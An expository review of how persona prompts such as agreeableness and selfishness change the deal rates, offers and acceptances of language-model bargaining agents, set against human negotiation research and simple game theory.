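# Personality and Exploitation in Bargaining Between Language-Model Agents

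## Bargaining games and the trait of agreeableness

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task by itself. Some of these agents negotiate, making and answering offers for a person or organisation (the principal) who does not approve each step. A written instruction called a persona prompt can tell an agent to be kind, stubborn, warm or selfish. Experiments have shown that this instruction changes how often agents reach a deal and how they divide its value. Researchers took the games for these experiments from economics and the personalities from psychology.

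Two agents are haggling over a used bicycle. The seller asks for $220. The buyer points to the worn tyres and offers $90. The seller comes down to $185, the buyer goes up to $120, and two offers later they settle on $150.

Each agent makes offers, which the other can accept, refuse, or counter with its own price. There is usually a deadline, so suppose these two can exchange at most ten offers. If they use all ten without agreeing, the negotiation ends in an impasse and each side gets its no-deal payoff: the owner keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the cash. The value of that payoff to each side determines its reservation price, the worst price it would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the owner would accept no less than $100 and the buyer would pay no more than $200. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and negotiation researchers call this span the bargaining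 range. The opening offers of $220 and $90 both fall outside it, which is fairly common because neither agent knows the other's limit. If the buyer's limit were $80, there would be no bargaining range, and an impasse would be the right result.

The surplus is the total gain from making a deal compared with making none. For the bicycle it is $100 at any price, and the price only determines how the buyer and seller split it. At $150 each side gains $50, while at $180 the seller gains $80 and the buyer $20. The reservation prices allow both deals, so the outcome depends on the offers and replies, which a negotiator's temperament can affect.

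### Alternating offers and the deadline

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, used a simplified version of this haggling in an early experiment on agents with assigned personalities. Two players divide $100. In round one, the first player proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the proposal in the next round, and the game lasts at most six rounds. If the sixth offer is refused, both players get nothing.

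Suppose the players deal in whole dollars, each cares only about its own money, and each knows this about the other. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working from the last move to the first.

- In round six the second player makes the offer. The first player now chooses between that offer and nothing, so it accepts anything above nothing, and the smallest such amount is $1. The second player offers $1 and keeps $99.
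- In round five the first player makes the offer. The second player can get $99 by waiting one more round, so it refuses anything less. The first player can hand over $99 now or collect its $1 a round later, and ends with $1 either way.
- In round four the second player makes the offer again. The first player has no more than $1 to look forward to, so the second player has no reason to offer more than that.

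The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players split the money $99 to $1 whether they settle in the first round or the last.

This lopsided result depends on who makes the last offer and on the money not shrinking between rounds. With five rounds instead of six, the first player would make the last offer and take the $99. If $10 disappeared before round six, the second player could get only $89 by waiting, so the first player could offer $90 in round five and keep $10.

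The result also depends on the first player accepting $1 in round six. That final round on its own is an ultimatum game: one person proposes a split, the other accepts or refuses it, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. When people play this game, proposers usually offer much more than the minimum, often near half, and many responders turn down low offers that the theory's selfish player would accept, even though refusing costs them money. If the first player would refuse $1, the second player must offer enough to be accepted, which changes the calculation for every earlier round.

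### One issue or several

In single-issue bargaining, such as over the bicycle or the $100, the parties divide one quantity, so each dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. Multi-issue bargaining covers several things, and the two sides may value them differently. Patrick Dunlop, a psychologist who studies personality at work, gives an example in the European Journal of Personality's *A conversation with Patrick Dunlop* (2018). A new employee might give up a larger raise for flexible working hours, while the employer might gladly grant flexible hours to save on the raise.

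In an invented example, full flexibility is worth 60 points to the employee and the full raise is worth 40. For the employer, withholding the raise is worth 60 points and withholding flexibility is worth 40. Neither gets any points without a deal. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the employee gets full flexibility and gives up the raise, each gets 60. This is logrolling, which means giving way on an issue one values less in return for a gain on an issue one values more, and here it raises the surplus from 100 points to 120.

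The deal down the middle was wasteful because both sides could have had more. Deals without such waste lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which neither side can gain without the other losing. The 60–60 deal is on the frontier. So is a contract that gives the employee both the flexibility and the raise, because any change that helps the employer hurts the employee. A deal can be on the frontier and still be grossly unfair. When two sides haggle over a price, every price within the bargaining range is on the frontier, and the only way to waste anything is to reach no deal. Negotiation researchers call haggling over a fixed sum distributive bargaining, and bargaining with room for trades integrative bargaining. Noh and Chang also ran an integrative game, in which two players value three goods in opposite orders.

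To compare deals by one number, researchers often use the Nash product, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies the two sides' gains over no deal. For the bicycle it is convenient to scale the gains so that the whole range from $100 to $200 counts as 1:

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
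| $180 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| $200 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is the same in every row, so it does not distinguish between the deals. The product is highest at the midpoint and falls to zero when one side gets nothing. It also rises when the surplus grows. In the employment example, the deal down the middle scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the logrolled deal scores 60 × 60 = 3,600.

The score is accurate only if the reservation prices used to calculate it are accurate. If the owner's real limit had been $160, a price of $180 would have been an even split. Someone who sees only the final price cannot tell whether one side did badly.

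### The Big Five

Psychologists who study negotiators mostly describe personality using the Big Five, five broad dimensions that each cover many narrower traits. Extraversion covers being sociable, assertive and talkative. Conscientiousness covers being careful, responsible and organised, and openness to experience covers curiosity and imagination. Neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability, is a tendency to be anxious, insecure and easily upset. The fifth dimension is agreeableness. Each dimension is a scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. Psychologists usually measure these traits with a questionnaire. In one common version, people rate how accurately each of 100 adjectives describes them, with 20 adjectives for each dimension. Researchers later used similar lists in persona prompts.

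Agreeableness ranges from antagonistic and distrustful to kind, trusting and cooperative. *Personality Similarity in Negotiations* (Wilson, DeRue and colleagues, 2016) follows the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae in describing the agreeable negotiator as sympathetic and "eager to help and be helped in return", and the disagreeable one as self-centred, competitive and sceptical of other people's intentions. The trait therefore combines a belief that the other side is probably honest with a preference for treating it generously. Either could cost a negotiator money. A buyer who believes a seller's story about a rival bidder will pay more, and so will one who disbelieves the story but wants to avoid a quarrel.

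Psychologists expected agreeableness to be a disadvantage in some situations, including haggling over a price, although it is an advantage in most of life. *Agreeableness and Its Consequences*, a review of 142 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), found that agreeableness is associated with desirable results on 93% of the 275 variables it covers.

### Agreeable people as negotiators

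Most later work cites Barry and Friedman's *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (1998), whose main conclusion is that agreeableness is a liability in bargaining over a price, but not where the parties have interests they can trade. The data are more mixed than this summary suggests, but *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) still reports the conclusion in that form. It treats agreeableness as closely related to warmth, meaning how friendly and attentive to the other side's interests a negotiator is.

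In the price study, 184 usable pairs of management students bargained over the unit price of an industrial commodity. Sellers had instructions to accept no less than $10 and buyers to pay no more than $35, which left a $25 range. The students had completed a personality questionnaire several weeks earlier, and their performance counted for a small part of their course grade. Barry and Friedman expected agreeable negotiators to open with less demanding offers, to be more prone to anchoring (the tendency of a first number to pull the reply towards it), and to settle for worse prices.

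Contrary to the first prediction, agreeable students opened about as aggressively as anyone else. The second prediction held up, though weakly. When the other side made the first offer, agreeable students made counteroffers closer to it. Agreeableness had no simple relation to how much money a negotiator gained. The correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation, was −.07 for buyers and −.06 for sellers, and chance could easily produce either figure. Agreeableness went with lower earnings only among sellers, and only after Barry and Friedman adjusted statistically for the midpoint between the opening offers. By a rough calculation from their figures, a seller more agreeable than about five in six of the others then earned some 67 cents a unit less.

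Agreeableness hurt mainly the sellers who had not been aiming high, and made little difference among those with an ambitious target price. Targets mattered far more than any trait, with correlations of .57 and .60 between target and eventual gain. The students reported their targets after bargaining, so some may have adjusted their memories to fit the result, but the gap between targets and traits is so wide that this can hardly explain all of it. Extraversion also lowered gains more than agreeableness did, at least for buyers, with a correlation of −.26.

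In the second study, 49 pairs of students negotiated a clause in a lease between the developer of a shopping mall and a large store. The clause governed how freely the store could use or sublet its space, and the parties could invent their own terms. Two coders rated the 43 agreements for their value to each side and for how well they served both. Agreeableness had no visible effect on any of these outcomes, and its correlation with a negotiator's own result was .00 for the store and −.06 for the developer. Cognitive ability, estimated from the students' admissions-test scores, did help, correlating at .50 with how well an agreement served both sides.

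Barry and Friedman argue that correlations so close to zero make a hidden effect unlikely. The correlations probably do rule out a large effect, but with only 43 agreements, a true correlation of .2 or even .3 in either direction could still produce similar figures. That would be larger than any effect of agreeableness in the price study. The two tasks also differed in much more than the room for trades, as Barry and Friedman acknowledge. The evidence that agreeableness hurts in one setting and not in the other is therefore suggestive at best.

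### How large the effect is

Later reviews agree that personality matters somewhat in negotiation, but they give little reason to think that agreeableness has much effect on earnings. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) pooled the existing studies and rejected the field's old consensus that individual differences are more or less irrelevant. Every Big Five trait except conscientiousness predicted at least one outcome, but the outcomes included negotiators' satisfaction as well as their earnings, so a trait could predict satisfaction without predicting earnings. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *How Much Does Personality in Negotiation Matter?*, which draws on a review by Elfenbein, reports that agreeable negotiators do slightly worse in distributive bargaining and finds no effect in integrative bargaining. Elfenbein's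 *Individual differences in negotiation* (2021) describes the empirical results as relatively weak.

Simple economic games allow a more exact figure, and *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled results from decades of them. In the ultimatum game, agreeableness correlates at .08 with proposers' generosity, across 16 samples and 2,400 people, and at .07 with responders' acceptance of poor offers. Squaring .08 gives the share of the variation in generosity associated with agreeableness, which is well under one per cent. The correlation with generosity rises to .16 when one person decides how much to give and the other has no say. That difference makes sense, since in the ultimatum game even a selfish proposer has to offer something the responder will accept.

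One reason for such small averages may be that the effect of agreeableness depends on the negotiating partner. In *Personality and Integrative Negotiations*, Amistad, Dunlop and colleagues (2018) had 148 participants play a manager and a new employee settling seven terms of a contract. The two sides' interests were directly opposed on some terms, others allowed trades, and both sides wanted the same contract length. The study measured agreeableness and honesty-humility, a trait from a rival six-factor model. People high in honesty-humility deal fairly, while those low in it will take advantage of others. Agreeable negotiators did better than disagreeable ones against partners high in honesty-humility but worse against partners low in it. These effects would partly cancel out in an average over all partners. In the European Journal of Personality interview, Dunlop guessed that ethical partners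 look out for the other side's interests and find them easier to discover when the other side is agreeable. He also warned that the result needed replication.

Wilson and colleagues found that two negotiators with similar levels of agreeableness reached agreement faster and with less conflict, whether both were agreeable or both were disagreeable.

*Misperceiving Negotiation Counterparts* reports experiments in which negotiators attributed the other side's behaviour to personality when it was mostly due to bargaining position. A seller with no other buyer, for example, will concede quickly and look very agreeable, whatever their personality. To show that a disposition costs a negotiator money, an experiment has to hold the reservation prices and no-deal payoffs fixed and vary only the disposition. Experimenters can do this easily with agents, but not with people, whose personalities they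 cannot assign.

The human studies mostly measured who got what in the deals that negotiators reached. In Barry and Friedman's price study, the range of prices both sides could accept was so wide that only four pairs failed to settle, so the study could not show whether agreeable people avoid impasses that stubborn people run into. Barry and Friedman raised the possibility that some dispositions lead to more agreements on worse terms, and others to fewer agreements on better terms.

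The weak human pattern does not always carry over to agents. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 dialogues between people arguing over a refund for a sports jersey with dialogues between agents in the same dispute. The agents ran on three models from 2024 and early 2025, with personality profiles that followed the distribution of traits among the people. More agreeable agents scored lower on all three models, whereas no Big Five trait was significantly related to the final score among the people.

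## How a personality is assigned to an agent, and what it changes

Researchers usually give an agent a personality by adding a few lines of text before its task instructions. The underlying model stays the same, so it can play a kind buyer in one run and a selfish buyer in the next. The wording of those lines and what researchers measure both vary a good deal between studies, which matters when two studies seem to disagree.

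### Ways of writing a persona prompt

Many persona prompts are lists of adjectives. In 1992 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published pairs of opposed adjectives that mark the two ends of each Big Five dimension. The pairs for agreeableness include unkind and kind, cold and warm, and harsh and lenient. Later researchers added qualifiers to turn each pair into a nine-step scale, which *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full. The scale for kindness runs from "extremely unkind" at step 1 through "very unkind", "unkind" and "a bit unkind" to "neither unkind nor kind" at step 5, then through the same qualifiers in reverse to "extremely kind" at step 9. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) used step 2 for its disagreeable agents, whose prompt begins "You are very unkind, very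 uncooperative, very selfish, very distrustful" and goes on to include cold, harsh and unsympathetic.

Other prompts describe a kind of person using the narrower qualities, called facets, that make up a trait. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) gives the example "You are a highly extroverted person: energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic".

A prompt can also name a role or a bargaining style. Zakazov and colleagues quote an earlier study's instruction to agents to be "cunning and sly" in their plans to get more than the opponent. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) builds roles for a buying-and-selling game out of Big Five traits. One role combines low agreeableness with high extraversion, and its description includes opening with a high anchor and pressing the other side to concede quickly.

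Descriptions like these come close to telling the agent how to bargain. If an agent is told to get more than its opponent and does, the experiment mainly shows that it can follow instructions. The word "kind" is less direct, since the agent still has to work out what a kind seller would charge. "Uncooperative" and "selfish" fall in between.

Researchers can also set a trait without a prompt by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, in which researchers find a direction in the activations that is associated with the trait, then shift the activations in that direction while the model runs. Other researchers have tried this technique on bargaining agents.

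### Questionnaires, language and offers

A persona prompt may change how a model fills in a personality questionnaire, how it writes, and which offers it makes and accepts. Much of the early work checked only the questionnaire, which a model nearly always answers in line with its prompt. When Zakazov and colleagues gave the models they studied a 300-item questionnaire, the scores followed the prompts. This is not very surprising, because a typical question, such as whether the respondent is helpful and unselfish, nearly repeats the prompt.

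Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a persona also changes behaviour. They gave an agreeable persona to 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it switched its answer. They could easily tell from the questionnaire answers which runs had the agreeable persona, but they mostly could not tell from the switching. The persona's statistical link with switching was close to zero or small, depending on how they had worded the persona. Giving way on a moral dilemma differs from giving way on a price, so a persona with no effect here might still have one in bargaining.

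An agreeableness prompt may also produce something other than the human trait. Zakazov and colleagues reran the Milgram experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. More agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, but agents with agreeable personas gave weaker ones. GPT-4o playing a highly agreeable teacher stopped at about the sixth level of shock on average, compared with the twenty-ninth when it had no persona. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the prompt mostly determined how good or evil the teacher was. If they are right, an "agreeable" bargaining agent might be fairer as well as softer, although psychologists would not expect softness to imply fairness.

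The way an agent writes is not a reliable guide to its results either, because agents that are hard to tell apart by their conversation may still get different results. Han, Kwon and Gratch tested the same personas in four settings, including small talk and a dispute between a buyer and a seller over a refund. Only the buyer had a persona. A separate model then rated each buyer's personality from the conversation, and its ratings of the high and low versions of a trait were closer together in the dispute than in small talk. Yet in the same kind of dispute, Kwon and colleagues found that more agreeable GPT-4 agents scored lower, whether they played the buyer or the seller.

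Keluskar and colleagues found the opposite combination when they had teams of three agents write computer games together. With the disagreeable prompt, disagreements rose from 2% to 51% of the communication among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. One agent called a teammate "you incompetent fool". The teams still reached about as many project milestones as before, 12.4 on average compared with 12.1. Of the four models tested, only Grok-3 did significantly worse. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that performance mostly held up because a code file has to satisfy the same rules however rudely its authors talk to each other. A negotiation has no such safeguard, because there is no deal until one side accepts an offer.

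### Two agents haggling over a product

Keluskar and colleagues took their bargaining task from *MultiAgentBench* (2025), a collection of tests for groups of agents. A buyer and a seller haggle over consumer products, such as a replacement remote control for an air conditioner. Each agent can name a price, accept the other side's offer or end the negotiation. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same persona. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition for each model and counted how many ended in agreement.

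The experiment compared agents with no persona, agents with a highly agreeable persona, agents with the "very unkind" persona, and agents with a low-agreeableness persona that avoided hostile words. The last group's persona was: "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy."

| Model | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Neutral wording |
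|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% or 40% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

The paper gives two figures for Claude without a persona, 40% in one table and 31% in another, with no explanation. The difference does not affect the direction of any result. Grok-3 did not reach agreement in any condition, so its deal rate cannot show an effect.

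With the disagreeable prompt, agents almost never reached a deal, even when they stayed businesslike. One GPT-4o sample starts like many human negotiations that end in a deal. The seller asks $50 for the remote control and praises its durability, and the buyer replies that the price is steep when cheaper ones are available.

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that making agents more agreeable has little effect, except for GPT-4o in bargaining. They attribute this to developers having already trained these models to be cooperative, which leaves little room to make them more so. Claude's results don't fit this explanation, because a rise to 60% is too large to be due to chance in samples of 100, whichever baseline is correct. DeepSeek's rise from 18% to 26% could well be due to chance.

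These deal rates do not show which agent got the better price. Both agents had the same persona, so the rates also cannot show one disposition taking advantage of another. A higher deal rate is not always an improvement, since an agent that accepts more offers may accept some it should refuse.

### Low agreeableness or obedience to hostile words

To test whether "very uncooperative" is simply an order to refuse, Keluskar and colleagues added a control in which agents had no personality but were told to keep proposing prices and never finalise a deal. As those instructions required, the control agents reached no agreements. Keluskar and colleagues then compared how often each kind of agent moved away from its opening offer at least once during a negotiation.

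The disagreeable agents behaved differently from the agents told never to accept, which suggests that the disagreeable prompt did not work as an order to refuse. On GPT-4o, the disagreeable agents moved off their opening offer in 90% of runs, close to the 95% for agents with no persona, while the never-accept agents did so in 63%. The disagreeable GPT-4o agents were still haggling but failed to accept anything. The reverse was true on DeepSeek, where the never-accept agents moved in 87% of runs, about as often as agents with no persona (88%), but the disagreeable agents moved in only 47%. Grok-3 was similar to DeepSeek, with 70% for never-accept agents and 56% for disagreeable ones, compared with 94% without a persona. Claude's never-accept agents ended the negotiation on the first turn and so never moved, while its disagreeable agents moved in 36% of runs.

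So the persona did more than stop agents from accepting offers, and its effect depended on the model. It made DeepSeek agents more rigid from the start, while GPT-4o agents kept revising their prices but then refused to make a deal. The measure is crude because it treats a one-dollar price cut the same as a twenty-dollar one.

The control rules out only the simplest form of the objection. An agent that bargains selfishly and uncooperatively after its prompt calls it "very selfish" and "very uncooperative" may still be obeying those words in a more elaborate way. The neutral wording, which contains no insulting adjectives, is a better test. It more than halved agreement on all three models. By a rough calculation from the table, this fall was about 60% of the one caused by the hostile adjectives on GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and somewhat more on Claude. The true share may be smaller, because the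 hostile prompt had already pushed agreement to zero, where it could fall no further.

The hostile adjectives also affected the agents' language. In the programming task, all four models had a very similar balance of arguing and agreeing under the hostile prompt. Under the neutral wording, the balance differed between models, and almost none of the agents expressed disagreement. Keluskar and colleagues suspect that words such as "cold" and "harsh" trigger reactions connected with the models' safety training, and warn that other studies using these adjectives may partly measure sensitivity to unpleasant prompts. They think low agreeableness does affect bargaining, but that the wording exaggerated the effect.

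That seems the most reasonable reading, though the two prompts differ in more than tone. The neutral version doesn't mention selfishness or distrust, which are probably the parts of disagreeableness that matter most when money is at stake. It does include being "skeptical of consensus", which an agent could easily take as a reason not to agree to a price. A cleaner comparison would keep the selfishness and express it politely. The 16% for GPT-4o shows that hostile language is not needed to make deals rarer, but without such a comparison it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the trait.

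### A selfish persona in the ultimatum game

In a much larger experiment, a persona changed the offers that agents made but had little consistent effect on which offers they accepted. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) collected over 400,000 decisions in the ultimatum game from 17 open models, which anyone can download and run, and compared them with the decisions of 4,166 people who had played the same game.

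The persona came from research on the Dark Factor of Personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own gain at other people's expense. Psychologists treat it as the common core of narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits. Each prompt gave the agent a level from 1 to 5 and a description of that level. The agent would "prioritize fairness and cooperation over personal gain" at level 1, while at level 5 it would "ruthlessly pursue" its own interests and might even enjoy the suffering of others.

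The game was a simplified version of the usual ultimatum game. A proposer with €40 chose between splitting it evenly and keeping €32. Every responder faced an offer of €8 and had to accept it or leave both sides with nothing. Each agent made one decision and had no memory of any other.

Proposers followed the persona closely. The share choosing the even split fell from 91% at level 1 to 17% at level 5, and it fell for all 17 models. Among human proposers, the share fell less steeply, from 90% in the least selfish of five bands to 34% in the most selfish.

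Responders did not follow it in any simple way. Agents accepted the €8 in 69% of cases at level 1, 92% at level 3 and 75% at level 5. The human responders grew much less willing to accept as selfishness rose, with a fall of 76 percentage points between the lowest band and the highest. (The paper's introduction states the human pattern the other way round, but its own figures are clear.)

Ferraz and colleagues describe the agents' acceptance as roughly flat, which is true on average but hides differences between models. Five models accepted every offer at every level, while another accepted only about one in five. On Qwen 2.5, acceptance dropped sharply as selfishness rose, much as it did among people. The persona level alone accounts for 4% of the variation in responders' decisions, and the combination of level and model accounts for another 26%. The persona therefore changed responders'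 choices on some models, in directions that partly cancelled out.

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, shows the same contrast. With 14 of the 17 models, proposers made fair offers less than half the time at one or more levels. Responders' acceptance rate fell below half with only six models, and with five of those it was already below half at level 1, the kindest persona.

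A small check on two proprietary models gave more extreme results. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 proposers always split the money evenly at levels 1 and 2 and never at level 3 or above. GPT-5.1 responders always accepted, whatever the level. GPT-4.1 responders switched erratically between accepting and refusing.

### Reasons that change while choices do not

Ferraz and colleagues also asked each agent to justify its decision in a sentence or two, and these justifications changed far more regularly than responders' choices did. The share that mentioned fairness fell from 89% at level 1 to 9% at level 5, while the share that mentioned gain rose from 30% to 73%. Both proposers and responders showed this trend. Proposers' selfish language and selfish offers rose together across the five levels, with a correlation of .89, but the correlation between responders' selfish language and their decisions was only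 .37.

Ferraz and colleagues infer that the persona affects the model's reasoning but that something, perhaps training, then stops it from affecting the choice. The experiment's design gives some grounds for doubting this, because each agent had to write its decision before its justification. A language model produces text in order, so the justification cannot have led to the choice. It may only be what a character with that persona would plausibly say after accepting €8. Some of the wording may also come from the prompt, which describes level 5 as "high". The share of justifications containing that word rose from 4% to 72%.

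A simpler possible explanation is that different personas can make the same choice for different reasons. A forgiving responder might accept €8 because it bears no grudge, and a greedy one because €8 is more than nothing. Each reason would fit both the persona and the decision, so the unchanged acceptance rate would not show that the persona had failed.

On either account, an agent's explanation of why it took a deal gives the person employing it only weak evidence about which deals it will take.

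### Why the results differ

Keluskar and colleagues found that a persona can reduce acceptance to zero, while Ferraz and colleagues found that it hardly affects acceptance on average. Several differences between the experiments could explain this apparent conflict.

Ferraz and colleagues favour an explanation based on payoffs. Psychologists have long argued that personality affects behaviour most in ambiguous situations. A proposer has to guess what the other side will accept, while a responder knows the choice is between €8 and nothing.

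The study by Zakazov and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Their ultimatum game also had a single round and explicit payoffs, with $10 to divide. They ran it on seven models, including GPT-4o, varied the size of the offer, set agreeableness at each of the nine steps, and repeated each combination 50 times. Acceptance tended to rise with agreeableness, so on GPT-4o an agreeable persona makes acceptance more likely both in a one-round game and in haggling. They also tried five ways of introducing the persona on GPT-4o-mini, and the direction of the effect was the same for each.

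The control was imprecise, though. On every model except the now obsolete GPT-4, raising the prompted agreeableness by a step sometimes made acceptance less likely. Prompts for openness to experience lowered acceptance on every model, whereas the human study that Zakazov and colleagues used for comparison found that more open people are more likely to accept.

The number of rounds may also matter. A responder who refuses in a one-round game loses the money at once. In the *MultiAgentBench* task, an agent that refuses can make a counteroffer, so each refusal seems to risk little, and a stubborn pair can keep refusing until they reach an impasse. The disagreeable GPT-4o agents, who kept changing their prices and almost never settled, fit this description. But the negotiations were short, averaging between two and four rounds, and Zakazov and colleagues found an effect of agreeableness in a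 one-round game. A persona can therefore affect acceptance without extra rounds, although they could make the effect larger. None of these studies tested this directly by giving the same persona to agents in one-round and many-round versions of the same game.

Part of the difference could also arise because Ferraz and colleagues tested only one offer, €8. Five models already accepted it every time, so a persona could not raise their acceptance rate. A less generous offer might have revealed an effect on those models. Zakazov and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the offer.

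The choice of trait probably explains the most. The adjectives for low agreeableness largely describe hostility and distrust, and a hostile responder has a reason to refuse a poor offer. The prompt from Ferraz and colleagues defines the Dark Factor largely as valuing one's own utility above other people's. For a responder that takes this literally, accepting €8 is the selfish choice. This would fit the rise and fall in acceptance. Agents accepted most often at level 3, where the description mentions selfish actions that "seem rational". Level 5 adds pleasure in others' suffering, which gives the agent a reason to give up €8 to see the proposer lose €32. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training resists the most selfish personas, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

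In a further test, they rewrote the personas for five of the models so that each mentioned the payoffs directly. The most selfish responder was now told that taking €8 is "objectively better" than taking nothing, and the least selfish that it felt compelled to answer unfair treatment even at a cost. Responders' choices then followed the persona much more closely. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −.29 to +.46. Among people it is −.31, so the original prompts had nearly matched the human pattern on these five models, and the rewritten ones reversed it.

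The rewritten prompts more or less included the answer, so the responders again seem to have been following instructions. Still, the result shows that responders' choices can change when the prompt makes clear what the persona implies for the decision. The word "selfish" alone is ambiguous, because a selfish responder could take the money or refuse to let someone else have more.

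## Agreeableness in price bargaining: more deals, smaller shares

An agent that accepts offers more readily should close more deals but gain less from each. Whether its principal gains or loses overall depends on the size of each effect, but most studies of agreeableness in price bargaining measure only one of them well.

### Deal rate and conditional payoff

Suppose an agent gets nothing when a negotiation fails. Its average payoff is then its deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement) multiplied by its conditional payoff (what it earns on average in the negotiations that do):

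average payoff = deal rate × conditional payoff

If the surplus is 100, an agreeable agent that closes 90% of its negotiations and gets 40 per deal averages 0.9 × 40 = 36 per negotiation. A hard agent that gets 60 per deal does better only if it closes more than 60% of its negotiations, because 0.6 × 60 is also 36. It would average 45 at a 75% deal rate and 30 at 50%.

The comparison changes if the principal has another offer, say one worth 20. The agreeable agent now averages 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38, and the hard agent needs a deal rate of only 45% to match it. If the other offer is worth 40, the hard agent does at least as well as the agreeable one, however often it fails to reach a deal. So an agreeable agent is a much better fit for a seller who has one interested buyer and badly needs the money than for a seller with many buyers.

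Comparing only closed deals can be misleading, because a hard agent's closed deals are not a random sample of its negotiations. Suppose half of all counterparts will concede 60 to anyone and the other half will never concede more than 20. An agreeable agent accepts both and averages 40. A hard agent rejects every 20, so it closes half its negotiations and averages 60 on those. It looks 20 points better, but it never got a better price than the agreeable agent from any counterpart, and its average across all negotiations is 30 when failures count as zero. A study therefore has to include the negotiations that end without a deal.

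The identity also applies to the pair's combined gain, which depends only on how often the two sides agree, because the surplus is the same at any price within the bargaining range. Keluskar and colleagues found that agreeable prompts on both sides nearly doubled GPT-4o's deal rate. If prices stayed within the range, the prompts also nearly doubled the two agents' combined gain. An agreeable agent is not guaranteed a similar gain when its counterpart has a different disposition.

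### GPT-4 agents haggling over second-hand goods

Huang and Hadfi (2024), in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, ran an early and fairly large test in which pairs of GPT-4 agents produced 1,499 dialogues over 60 second-hand listings. The listings came from a collection of online haggling between people and ranged from phones and furniture to cars. Each agent received a random level of each Big Five trait, on a six-step scale, and a prompt with three adjectives for each trait in shuffled order. The seller had a listing price and the buyer had a target price, each hidden from the other, and they had up to 20 rounds to negotiate. A separate copy of GPT-4 read each message and recorded the price on offer and whether the speaker had accepted or walked away.

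Since the traits were assigned at random, a correlation between a trait and a result should reflect the trait's effect. The table gives the correlations for agreeableness on GPT-4 and for a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. These are rank correlations, which measure how closely a higher rank on one scale is associated with a higher rank on the other.

| Correlation of agreeableness with | GPT-4 seller | GPT-4 buyer | Llama 3 seller | Llama 3 buyer |
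|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own utility | −.262 | −.056 | −.252 | −.236 |
| Concession | +.261 | +.051 | +.153 | +.118 |
| Reaching a deal | +.052 | +.065 | +.121 | +.055 |
| Joint utility | +.118 | +.054 | −.158 | +.151 |
| Number of rounds | −.223 | −.136 | −.151 | −.177 |

Agreeable GPT-4 sellers conceded more, settled sooner and got worse prices, but they reached a deal slightly more often. Of the five traits, agreeableness had the largest effect on sellers' results, with a correlation of −.262. Conscientiousness came next and helped sellers, with a correlation of +.127. All the GPT-4 coefficients are below .3 in size, and agreeableness accounts for only about 7% of the variation in sellers' ranks. That is still much more than Barry and Friedman found among human sellers.

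Agreeableness affected price much less for GPT-4 buyers than for GPT-4 sellers, but with Llama 3 it hurt both roles about equally. The results therefore don't support a general rule that agreeableness hurts sellers more than buyers. The difference with GPT-4 may be partly due to the buyer's prompt, which allowed every buyer, even a disagreeable one, to accept a higher price if the item was really good.

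Huang and Hadfi repeated the test on GPT-3.5 and concluded that it showed no significant correlations. However, their table marks several correlations for agreeableness as significant, including one of +.263 between a buyer's agreeableness and reaching a deal.

### What the utility figure leaves out

The utility score runs from 0 at an agent's reservation price to 1 at its ideal price. The listings did not include reservation prices, so Huang and Hadfi invented them by assuming that the range of prices acceptable to both sides covered 70% of the gap between the buyer's target and the seller's listing price. They used the reservation prices only for scoring and never showed them to the agents.

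In one sample dialogue, a very disagreeable seller lists an iPhone at $160, and a slightly agreeable buyer hopes to pay $144. The buyer explains that money is tight and that the phone is for an elderly parent. The seller replies that this isn't a charity, and the buyer pays the full $160. If the assumed range sits in the middle of the gap, the buyer's limit was about $158, so it would have done better to walk away, but nobody had told the agent that it had a limit. An experiment like this can show who concedes more, but it is a poor test of whether an agreeable agent accepts deals that it should refuse.

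Huang and Hadfi's utility formula requires a price, and they do not give a value for negotiations that end without one. Their utility correlations therefore probably cover only closed deals, in which case −.262 would describe payoff conditional on reaching a deal. They also report correlations with success rather than deal rates, so readers cannot calculate expected payoff by multiplying the deal rate by the average payoff from closed deals.

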